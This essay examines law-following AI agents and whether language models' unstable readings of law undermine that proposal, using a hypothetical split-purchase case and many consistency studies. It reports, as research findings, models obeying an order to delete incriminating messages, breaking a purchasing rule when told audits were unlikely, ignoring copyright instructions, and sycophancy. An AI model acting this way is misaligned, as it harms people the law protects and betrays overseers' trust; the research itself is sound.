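# Unstable legal interpretation as a threat to law-following AI agents

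## How an AI agent that must obey the law comes to interpret it

Law-following AI is a proposal to build AI agents that refuse their principals' illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. An AI agent is a system, now usually a large language model with access to software tools, that pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as sending messages, placing orders, moving money, and writing and running programs. Its principal is the person or body it acts for. The idea belongs partly to legal scholarship and partly to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as people want. Legislatures write laws in ordinary language, so somebody has to work out what the words require in each case, and a law-following agent has to do this itself.

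### The proposal

The fullest statement comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*. They write about agents more capable than any that existed at the time, able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though they expect that a statute would need a less demanding definition. Such an agent could be perfectly loyal to its principal and still be dangerous. They call a loyal agent without legal scruples an "AI henchman". Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, a henchman obeys the law when getting caught would harm its principal more than obeying would, and otherwise breaks it. A law-following agent is supposed to obey even when breaking the law would be better for its principal.

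Researchers have begun to test both halves of the definition. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a trial of illegal orders, in which a chief executive tells an agent to delete messages that incriminate the company. Over ten runs, Amazon's Nova 2 always complied, xAI's Grok-4 complied in half, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Illegal means are harder to spot than illegal orders. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski and Ibrahim (2025) give agents harmless requests that they could fulfil lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection and discrimination. No one orders anything illegal, so the agent has to recognize for itself that one way of fulfilling the request is against the law.

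O'Keefe and colleagues leave partly open which laws should bind such an agent. They give the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) much higher priority than the rule against jaywalking. They also accept that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk, since it can be hard to predict how a law will apply to given facts. Because the law currently places duties on persons, and AI systems are not persons, they propose that it treat agents as "legal actors", a new category that bears duties without necessarily holding any rights.

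O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, think the case for requiring AI agents to obey the law is strongest for agents that do government work. Much of what restrains human officials is the personal threat of prosecution, a lawsuit or disgrace. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner loses this remedy. The agent is not a "person" who can be sued under the statute, so the state has no damages to cover. The state itself is immune, and the medical staff acted in good faith on a forgery. Since nobody would have to compensate the prisoner, the safeguard has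 to be built into the agent's design. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest that Congress fund government agents only if the government first shows that they are law-following. They take no strong position on agents in private hands.

### Why the law, and not the principal's wishes or the developer's morals

An agent is "intent-aligned" if it reliably does what its principal intends. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to be intent-aligned as well as law-following, because an agent that was only intent-aligned would help a criminal commit crimes. The usual supplement to intent alignment is value alignment, in which the developer adds moral limits that the principal cannot override. The ​difficulty is deciding whose morals to use. In early 2024, Google's Gemini, which the company had tuned to show a diverse range of people, produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers of 1943,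 and critics concluded that Google's staff had built their own politics into the product.

The law gives an AI agent limits that its developer did not invent. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, name four advantages of law over morality. Law has more legitimacy, because democratic institutions enact it. It has authoritative sources, since lawyers broadly agree to look in constitutions, statutes and decided cases, while moral philosophers have no such list. It is more precise about what it forbids. Its disputes can also be resolved, because there are procedures for authoritatively settling what a law means. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, make a modest case for a similar program, treating compliance as a "lower bound" to which other kinds of alignment can add.

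Legitimacy and authoritative sources concern where the rules come from, while precision and resolvability also assume that someone can say what the rules mean. "Do not split a purchase to avoid the bidding limit" is much more precise than "be fair to suppliers", yet two honest officials can disagree about whether a particular pair of invoices breaks it. A court or another official body resolves such disputes, usually after the act and only if somebody brings the case. An agent about to place an order has no ruling on it, only the text, perhaps some earlier cases, and its own conclusion.

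O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote quoting a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He holds that a written law must always be interpreted before it is applied, and that the law is legitimate only when its interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. This doesn't make morality a better guide than law, because an agent must interpret moral maxims too, and has less to help it do so.

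### From coded rules to legal texts

Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would interpret the law. As O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan recount, the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey pointed out that a court can order a robot to ignore race, but someone must then translate the order into code the robot can use. Ashley Deeks similarly expected that programmers of autonomous weapons would have to encode every applicable rule of the law of armed conflict in advance. This approach seemed unlikely to succeed because that law requires, for instance, that an attacker weigh harm to civilians against "military advantage", for which nobody has a formula.

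Language models removed the need to translate statutes, because they can read them as written and, with a search tool, look up the current version. O'Keefe and colleagues cite results from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled the rules themselves with only 59.2% accuracy. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, but O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades by 2025. Developers already rely on this ability. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains a general instruction to comply with applicable laws and leaves the model to work out what those laws are.

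Something changed hands in the process. A coded rule is also somebody's interpretation of the law, but the programmer settles it before anyone uses the system, other people can inspect it, and in an ordinary rule-based program the same inputs give the same answer every time. An agent that consults the statute itself reaches its conclusion at the moment of acting. That conclusion, about what a legal text requires or permits on given facts, is the agent's reading. (The word implies nothing about a mind. A calculator can have a reading in this sense if someone connects it to a tax code.)

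O'Keefe and colleagues say that a human lawyer should interpret the law for an AI agent in some cases. But a busy agent may meet legal questions all day, and if it stopped for each one it would lose much of the speed that makes it useful. They concede that a large and unavoidable loss of efficiency would make their whole proposal much less attractive. It would also give principals a reason to prefer henchmen, which do not face these delays. They therefore expect agents to handle most legal questions alone or with the help of specialist "AI lawyers", and to consult people in the hard cases. This arrangement is sensible, but the agent must still interpret the law, because deciding which cases are hard is itself a legal judgment that it makes before consulting a lawyer.

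### One decision, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a public agency uses an AI purchasing agent that may make purchases below $10,000 without competitive bids but may not split a purchase "to avoid" that limit. The agent faces two orders of $6,000 each for related equipment, and it must judge whether placing them separately would break the rule against splitting.

The agency is fictitious, but rules like this one are common. Southeastern Louisiana University's *Artificial Division of Purchases* forbids staff to divide a purchase artificially to keep it under $10,000, unless they have a good-faith business basis. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, forbids buyers to break a requirement into smaller purchases "merely to" escape the rules that apply above a threshold, according to the text on FindLaw. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement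 Guidance for Federal Grants* puts that threshold at $15,000 for most transactions. A purchasing rule is hardly part of the core criminal or constitutional law that O'Keefe and colleagues would start with, but it governs public officials and is short enough to take in at a glance.

The agent first has to notice that there is a legal question, and nothing in the orders indicates one. Each is for $6,000, which is under the limit, and an agent that handles them an hour apart may approve both without comparing them.

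If the agent does notice, it must then find the rule. The $10,000 limit is probably in its instructions, but the ban on splitting may be in another chapter of the purchasing manual. A careful agent would also look for official guidance and past audit decisions, but suppose there are none.

The agent must now interpret what it means to split a purchase "to avoid" the limit. The rule may forbid dividing a purchase only when someone does so to escape competitive bidding, in which case motive decides. Or it may forbid dividing any single need that comes to more than $10,000, because the effect is the same and motives are easy to disguise. If motive decides, the agent must determine whether escaping the bids has to be the only motive, as the federal "merely" suggests, or can be one of several. It must also decide what counts as one purchase. For federal purchase cards, the official guidance *Split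 Purchases* (undated) defines the requirement as the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase, so a cardholder who buys each item as the need becomes known has made separate purchases. The invented agency has adopted no such test.

The agent must then establish the facts. It needs to find out whether the department that wants the equipment knew, when it sent the first order, that it would need the second, and whether either item is of any use without the other. It may have a full correspondence to go on, or only a two-line request form. If motive matters, the agent must also decide whether the relevant motive is the department's or its own. The words "to avoid" bring a mental element into a $12,000 equipment order, and how to apply laws with such an element to AI agents is one of the problems that O'Keefe and colleagues leave for later research.

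The agent then acts, refuses or asks for advice. If it concludes that these are two purchases, it places both orders. This is a permissive reading, meaning one under which the action the agent is considering is lawful. If it concludes that they are one purchase, it refuses to place them separately, and may offer to put the whole $12,000 out to bid. It can also ask someone. *Split Purchases* tells human cardholders to check with their legal advisor when they are unsure, and an agent could have the same instruction, but an agent that is confident in a wrong reading would not ask.

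An agent can also break a rule it has read correctly. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing bot, under a regulation on purchases over $1,000 that favored vendors with an environmental certificate. The certified vendors cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the regulation was a plain command and there was no other pressure to break it, ten of the twelve models chose a certified vendor every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the compliance of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and in 96% of more than 6,000 violations the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule. A vendor either has a certificate or doesn't, so the rule needed little interpretation when it was a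 command. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) provides similar evidence. With no special instruction, agents and people infringed copyright at similar rates, but under an explicit instruction to respect intellectual property, the agents were substantially more likely than the people to choose copyrighted material.

Those are mostly failures of obedience, which law-following design is meant to prevent. Suppose engineers succeed in building an agent that never takes an action it has concluded is illegal. The agent still has to reach a conclusion about the two orders, and if that conclusion is wrong, it can break the law despite its obedience.

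### The argument under test

This is where the objection to law-following AI comes in. It grants the obedience and asks what the agent is obeying. If the agent would approve the two orders on Monday and refuse them on Tuesday, with the same rule and the same facts before it, then the instruction to obey the law has not told the agency, or a supplier who hoped to bid, what the agent will do. The worry has some initial support. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that consistent interpretation of natural-language rules is hard even for people doing routine work, and may be harder still for current AI agents. On the other side, nothing forces a designer to leave the reading to the agent's own judgment, and O'Keefe and colleagues treat the question of how an agent should decide what the law requires as open. The argument takes the agent's own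 judgment as the starting point, and it concerns the models that exist now. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A law-following agent acts on its own reading of the law.
2. A reading constrains the agent only if other people can predict it.
3. The readings of current models are unstable: they change when neither the law nor any legally relevant fact has changed.
4. Therefore the law does not reliably constrain these agents.

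## What an unstable reading of the law is, and how often language models give one

The argument's third premise, that current models' readings change when neither the law nor any legally relevant fact has changed, can be tested by experiment. An experimenter could give the purchasing agent the two $6,000 orders a hundred times, with the same rule and the same correspondence, and record how often it concludes that it may place them separately. If it reaches the same conclusion every time, its reading is stable under repetition. If it permits separate orders in ninety runs and refuses them in ten, then whether other suppliers get to bid depends on which answer it happens to give when it handles the real orders.

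### A measure of disagreement

Let p be the probability that a model finds an act lawful on a single run, and assume that runs are independent. Two runs disagree if the model finds the act lawful on the first and unlawful on the second, or the reverse. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). It is highest, at 50%, when p = 0.5, but is still 18% at p = 0.9 and about 2% at p = 0.99.

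Rewording a question can reveal instability that repeating it misses. If a model finds the act lawful with probability p under one wording and q under another, the two wordings produce different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is 1 and q is 0, the model gives the opposite answer whenever the wording changes, but an experimenter who only repeated questions would call it perfectly stable. Full stability requires the probability to stay close to 1, or to stay close to 0, under every presentation of the question that leaves the law and the relevant facts unchanged. Nobody can try every presentation, so a test can reveal instability but can't quite rule it out.

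### Where the changes come from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking one. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable word. Even then, commercial models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) suggests some causes, though outsiders cannot check them because the systems are proprietary. One is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and another is that a company may send identical requests to different machines. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

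Wording and format can also make a reading unstable. A person can ask whether an order is lawful or whether it is unlawful, and list "approve" before or after "refuse". An agent may encounter similar variation without anyone rewording the question, through the layout of a request form, the order in which it opens documents, or the notes it wrote earlier.

A reading may also shift with who is asking and what they want. AI researchers call a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want "sycophancy". Coan and Surden (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, report that models' output on constitutional questions is highly sensitive to counterarguments and to the wording of the prompt. Sensitivity to counterarguments is harder to condemn than sensitivity to the order of two options, because a good argument ought to move a reader. It becomes a defect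 when the same argument persuades the model if a department head makes it but not if a supplier does, or when the model always sides with whoever spoke last.

Finally, developers replace their models. When an agency upgrades its purchasing agent, the new model may interpret the same rulebook differently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared models from different companies, though not successive versions of one model, and found that any two gave the same answer between 70% and 79% of the time. On their questions, switching supplier would therefore have changed between 21% and 30% of the answers. An update could also alter an agent's reading of every contract it handles, if the old and new versions disagreed about what a contract is. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes an experiment on whether models treat a contract as a promise that one must keep or, as the judge Oliver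 Wendell Holmes thought, as a choice between performing and paying damages.

### Wrong answers, new laws and new facts

Instability is easy to confuse with error. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), which argues against using language models in judges' chambers, treats whether a model's answers are reproducible separately from whether they are correct. Two models that each score 90% on a hundred legal questions can differ in stability. One might get the same ninety right and the same ten wrong on every run, so it is perfectly stable, and asking again would not correct its errors. The other might have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Two of its runs would disagree on about eighteen questions, but a majority vote over five runs would be right 99% of the time.

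Real models make both sorts of mistake. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports on models that answered each question of the American law school admission test five times. The test examines reasoning, not knowledge of law. On one official test of 77 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got two wrong on the first run, and a majority vote over the five runs corrected neither. On a set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 mistakes.

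A model can also lean steadily in one direction without being plainly wrong. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on twenty-five questions about what is "reasonable", a word that legislatures and courts often use. The models' answers varied less than the human answers and mostly stayed within their range, but they appeared to favor governments and corporations more than the human answers did. Such a lean might give an affected person a serious complaint, but it does not make the model's reading unstable.

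A law-following agent should change its reading when the law or the legally relevant facts change. If the agency raises its limit to $15,000, for example, the agent should start approving the two orders together. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a case that researchers had earlier given to professional judges and to students, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which matched the students. The judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. A reading that changes with precedent is not unstable in the sense used here, because precedent is part of the law.

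The definition relies on knowing which facts are legally relevant, though, and that can itself be in dispute. Suppose the agent refuses the two orders after learning that the department hoped to avoid a tender. The agent has responded to a relevant fact if the rule against splitting depends on motive, but to an irrelevant one if the rule depends only on whether the department had a single need. Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by changing things that no lawyer would think relevant, such as the order of the options, or by changing nothing at all.

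### The clear core and the doubtful edge

Instability is hardest to distinguish from legal indeterminacy, the condition in which the legal materials do not settle on one answer. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of how indeterminacy arises, in a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart thought that every general rule has a core of settled meaning and an edge, which he called the penumbra, where whoever applies the rule has to make a choice. For example, a rule forbidding vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but it may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. His example was a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but one hesitates to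 say that the rule forbids it.

The rule against splitting purchases has the same structure. A clerk who has one $12,000 copier billed in two halves, and writes in an email that this will avoid a tender, has broken the rule on any reading. Someone who buys a desk in March and an unrelated heater in October has not. The two orders for related equipment are a borderline case, at least until someone finds out more about what the department knew.

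If an agent changes its answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong when the case is at the core of the rule, but possibly neither is wrong when the case is at the edge. Even then, the people affected by the agent cannot tell which answer they will get. An indeterminate rule does not have to produce an unstable reading, though. An agent that always resolved doubts about splitting in favor of a tender would be as predictable at the edge as at the core.

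Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much of the law is open to more than one reading. Critical legal studies, a left-wing movement that began in American law schools in the late 1970s, held that nearly all of it is. On this view, statutes and cases embody opposed principles, such as freedom of contract and fairness between the parties, and a trained lawyer can build a respectable argument for either side of almost any dispute by choosing which principle to stress. The movement's members did not deny that judges' decisions are often predictable. Joseph Singer, for one, attributed this to the conventions and outlook that judges share rather than to the law itself.

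Lawrence Solum answered the critics in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987) by drawing a distinction they had blurred. The law is determinate on a case if the legal materials allow exactly one result, indeterminate if they allow any result, and "underdeterminate" if they rule out some results but leave several open. Hard cases are usually underdeterminate, so the existence of two good arguments does not show that the law allows any result. Ken Kress argued in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989) that the law is at most moderately indeterminate, because the critics had overlooked how common easy cases are. For example, nobody litigates whether a sedan is a vehicle.

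For a purchasing agent, Kress and Solum seem the better guides, since most of its orders will raise no legal question that two officials would argue over. The experiments mostly use questions from disputes that reached the appeal courts or that scholars chose for their difficulty. If Kress and Solum are right, these questions are unusually hard, and the rates of instability they produce are a poor guide to an agent's ordinary work. The questions would be a fair sample of the law only if critical legal studies were right. Singer's point still applies to the hard questions, because where predictability comes from the reader's habits and not from the text, it matters a great deal whether the reader has settled habits.

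### The same question, twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built their test from 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, and changed the names because the models being tested had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win, repeating each question twenty times in identical words at temperature 0. They counted a question as unstable if any answer differed from the others.

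Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The experimenters also tested o1, which reasons at length before it answers and whose temperature users cannot set below 1. It was unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28%), so it was probably more stable than GPT-4o despite the higher temperature.

These percentages are not the chance that two runs disagree. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time has about a 64% chance of giving at least one different answer in twenty runs, but two runs will disagree only 9.5% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were nearly, but not fully, unanimous on a disproportionate number of questions, so someone who asked either model a question twice would have received contradictory answers at a much lower rate than the headline percentages. Claude 3.5 had far fewer unstable questions, but they did not cluster near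 unanimity.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that one model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In a case about commercial speech, for example, the models' answers varied on whether a restriction went further than necessary. One would expect such variation in the borderline cases Hart described, and the real judges had split as well. The models agreed with the courts' actual decisions between 46% and 54% of the time, which is about the rate expected from chance.

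Doubt in the law cannot fully explain the instability, however. If it did, all three models should have been unstable on the same questions. They were all unstable on only 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if their instability were completely unrelated, and the correlations between the models were weak. Most of the instability was specific to the model, which makes it hard to predict by studying the law.

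Experiments outside the law show that language models differ widely in how consistently they judge the same material. Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports how often these graders change their verdict when someone repeats the request. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed between 0.13% and 0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from the same company, changed between 5% and 10%. Graders are usually less consistent on harder tasks. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), sixteen graders agreed with their own earlier verdicts an average of 94.3% of the time on an easier set of tasks and 91.1% on a harder one. However, when the experimenters swapped the order of the answers being compared, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder set.

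### The same question in other words

American judges often ask what a legal text would mean to an ordinary speaker of English. In a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline, the federal judge Kevin Newsom consulted chatbots about the word, reasoning that models trained on so much ordinary writing should reflect how people use it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested that reasoning in *Prompting from the bench*. They gave fifteen models 138 short insurance scenarios, such as one about whether a damaged satellite navigation unit counts as a car "accessory", and asked whether the policy covered the loss. They put each question in nine formats, using "yes or no" in some and "no or yes" in others. In some they asked whether the person was *not* covered, in some they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with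 a statement, and in some they offered two options, A and B, in either order.

Models gave the same answer in all nine formats for only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. In one pair of formats, the experimenters asked the model whether it agreed with the statement "John is covered" or the statement "John is not covered". The share of scenarios in which the largest Llama model found coverage differed by more than 40 percentage points between the two, although the policy and the loss were the same.

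Requiring the same answer in all nine formats is a strict standard, and some of the formats, such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, met that standard on only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but it gave the same answer in at least seven formats on 125 of them. Confusing formats do not explain all of the inconsistency, though. When Purushothama and colleagues excluded the four formats that most often produced a deviant answer, the models still gave the same answer across the remaining five on only a third of the items.

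Three of the models in the experiment gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the question in its plainest form. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. This kind of stability is useless, since an agent that approved every order, or refused every one, would also be perfectly predictable.

Most of the fifteen models had little training beyond the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the experimenters recorded the probability of the first word of the answer without letting the model reason. This design suited a test of Newsom's faith in the sheer quantity of training text. It is less suited to assessing law-following AI, since nobody would build an agent on such a model. The subtitle of an earlier version, *Not ready for the bench* (2025), calls legal interpretation by language models unstable in general. The 2026 version concludes more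 narrowly that large-scale training on text is not enough by itself, and allows that newer models or methods may do better. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) found that one newer model, GPT-5, was relatively robust to changes of format when it could reason first, although its answers still matched those of ordinary people poorly.

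The law professor Jonathan Choi was more critical in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, first circulated in 2025. He concluded that models' judgments depend heavily on the phrasing of the prompt, the method of extracting an answer from the output, and the choice of model. To test the effect of phrasing, he had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, then measured how the probabilities that models assigned to the two possible answers varied across the paraphrases.

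Choi's five disputes came from an article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who favor using language models to interpret contracts and have since recalculated his results. Choi reported how widely the probabilities spread, while their *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) estimates how often the verdict itself changes. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that rephrasing flipped GPT-4.1's verdict at most 1.8% of the time in one dispute, at most 3.0% in another, and between 2% and 9% in a third. In the remaining two, it flipped between 28% and 52% of the time and between 31% and 47%. They also point out that Choi's two measures of a model's confidence sharply disagree. In one dispute, the first implies that the verdict flips at least 28% of the time, and the second implies that it flips at most 3.5%.

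Arbel and Hoffman have a side in this debate, but their figures are not much of a defense of the models, since the verdict was close to a coin toss on two of the five disputes. GPT-4.1 was fairly steady on the other three, so a general label such as "unreliable" hides a large difference between questions. Because all five disputes came from contested litigation, nobody could have predicted from lawyers' disagreement alone which ones the model would waver on. Some of the flips may also be legitimate because, as Purushothama and colleagues note, Choi's paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially, which can alter the facts.

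Better evidence for the models comes from Arbel and Hoffman's own experiment. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Models recovered the term 88% of the time and experienced lawyers 59%. Different models under different prompts kept arriving at the same answer. The models' success rate fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed on something unusual.

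All these experiments changed the wording of the question. Rewording the rule can also change a model's answer, even when the rule's meaning stays the same. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on applying customer-support rules to conversations in Korean. Changing a rule from a positive statement to an equivalent negative one changed 14.1% of the verdicts when the rule was in Korean and 12.1% when it was in English. Switching between a condition and an exception had a similar effect. These were company rules, not laws, but legislatures also choose between wordings such as "only if" and "unless".

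### Newer models

All the models in the three legal experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated any of the experiments on the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is a study of contracts, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It tested ten systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The study used thirty randomly chosen contracts, with one statement for each, and requested every judgment twelve times, three times in each of four arrangements. The model judged the statement alone, judged only that statement when it appeared among sixteen others, or judged all seventeen with that statement placed first or last.

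Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 of the 30 statements correctly all twelve times, gave the same wrong answer every time on one, and changed its answer on the other five. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer on only two, which made it the most consistent of the nine language models, but it had the lowest average accuracy because it gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on six statements. Those six answers may reflect a different reading of the contracts from that of the annotators, whose labels Zhang and colleagues took as correct. Thirty statements are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that a current model can answer consistently and still be wrong.

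In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of presentation. When they sent Claude Sonnet 5 the same request twelve times, it gave the same answer every time on 29 of the 30 statements, but when they varied the arrangement, the number fell to 23. Identical requests had also made some mistakes look more settled than they were. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time on five statements when the request stayed the same, but on only one when it varied. For this model, at least, the randomness that worried Blair-Stanek and Van Durme has almost gone, and most of the remaining instability comes from presentation. The same may be true of Claude Haiku 4.5, which hardly ever changed a verdict on repetition in *Pinned and Still Unstable* but changed its answer on nine of Zhang and colleagues' thirty statements.

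On another 93 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time in 76 cases and was correct in 70 of those. Instability is not confined to the most contested part of the law, since Zhang and colleagues did not select their questions for difficulty and no court had divided over them. Instability seems to be falling. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, the steadiest model on one set of items was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which changed 3.8% of its verdicts when the Korean wording of the rule changed. The small GPT-5.4 nano changed 24.3%.

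### From the chat window to the agent's working day

In each of these experiments, the model receives a legal question and the text or facts it needs to answer. An agent's questions are mostly easier, which should make its answers more stable, but they come up in the middle of other work. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of the legal questions an agent meets are easy, with a 99.9% chance of the usual answer, and that 2% are hard, with a 70% chance. Two runs of the agent would then disagree on about 1% of all questions, and the hard questions would account for about four-fifths of the disagreements. A busy agency might tolerate that overall rate, but a supplier whose case is among the hard ones would face a 42% chance that a second run would have gone the other way.

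The steps around the reading, from noticing the legal question to gathering the facts, probably make an agent's conclusions less stable, because each step can go differently on different runs. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gives some idea of how much an agent can miss. In its long research tasks, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, met about 85% of the weighted requirements for an answer but produced a complete answer only 42.9% of the time. The gaps were often a specific statute, a controlling authority or a necessary interpretation. An agent that finds the official guidance on one run and misses it on the next may well reach two different conclusions, even if it always interprets a given page the same way.

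Searching can also turn up misleading material. According to *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, models working on legal questions have trouble telling useful retrieved citations from misleading ones, and superficial formatting affects their answers. A chat test in which the experimenter supplies the right text leaves out both difficulties.

A direct test of the third premise would use ordinary purchasing files with a few split orders among them. The experimenter would run an agent through the whole job repeatedly, changing only details no lawyer would think relevant, such as the order of the emails or the name of the department head, and then count the orders it placed on some runs and refused on others. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

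## Knowing the agent's reading in advance

The argument's second premise, that a reading constrains an agent only if other people can predict it, is false if taken literally. An agent that refuses every order it concludes is illegal is limited by its conclusions, even if nobody can predict them. But other people cannot make use of a limit they cannot predict. The agency cannot plan its purchases around it, and a supplier cannot tell whether there will be a tender. The premise therefore depends on a further claim, that other people should be able to rely on a legal constraint, which legal philosophers have defended at length.

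### Rules that people can act on

Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) gives the best-known account of what a legal system needs for people to be able to live by it. It tells the story of a king named Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. At one stage Rex writes a code, keeps it secret and decides disputes by it. If he applies it faithfully, the code constrains him, but his subjects cannot use it to plan. In the end he publishes a code that is clear, consistent and possible to obey, but his judgments have no discernible relation to it.

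Each failure corresponds to a requirement. Laws should be general, published, prospective (made before the acts they govern), clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably constant over time, and officials should act according to the rules they have declared. Fuller called this last requirement congruence and listed mistaken interpretation first among the things that can destroy it. He thought a complete failure to meet any one of the eight would leave a country with no legal system, but he regarded partial failure as normal.

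An agency's written rules can meet the requirements of clarity and constancy and still fail its suppliers. Suppose its rule against splitting orders is plainly worded and has not changed in ten years, but its agent approves separate orders on Monday and refuses them on Tuesday. The rule that suppliers actually face has changed overnight. In Fuller's terms this is a failure of congruence, though a supplier would experience it as a law that keeps changing. Clearer drafting would help only if the wording had caused the problem, but most of the instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured was specific to the model.

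In "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), the Oxford philosopher Joseph Raz derived a similar list from the idea that the law must be able to guide the behavior of the people subject to it. Raz rejected Fuller's claim that this capacity was a moral achievement and compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife a good one whatever its owner cuts. But he agreed that guidance depends on whoever applies the law as well as on the text. Planning by the law is pointless if a court will decide the case on some other ground. Raz was writing about judges, but the same is true of a purchasing agent whose decision takes effect at once and may never come before a judge.

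Neither writer asked for certainty. Raz thought some vagueness unavoidable and some official discretion desirable, so a few unpredictable readings do not put an agent outside the rule of law. The limit is a matter of degree, and American courts have had to decide where it falls in actual cases.

### Fair notice in American courts

Under the American doctrine of "void for vagueness", a criminal statute is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and judges can enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a statute that imposed at least fifteen years in prison on a felon caught with a gun who had three earlier convictions for certain crimes. These included any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Court had already interpreted those words in four cases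 without finding a usable test, and this time it struck the clause down. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that lower courts disagreed about what question to ask. He accepted that they would sometimes disagree about particular crimes, since even clear laws produce close cases.

A purchasing agent that looks for a motive on some runs and for a single need on others behaves like those lower courts. One that always asks about motive, and wavers only when the evidence of motive is thin, is in a better position, because the law has long tolerated that sort of doubt. Holmes observed in *Nash v. United States* (1913), which upheld the criminal part of the main antitrust statute, that people's fate often depends on judging some matter of degree as a jury will later judge it.

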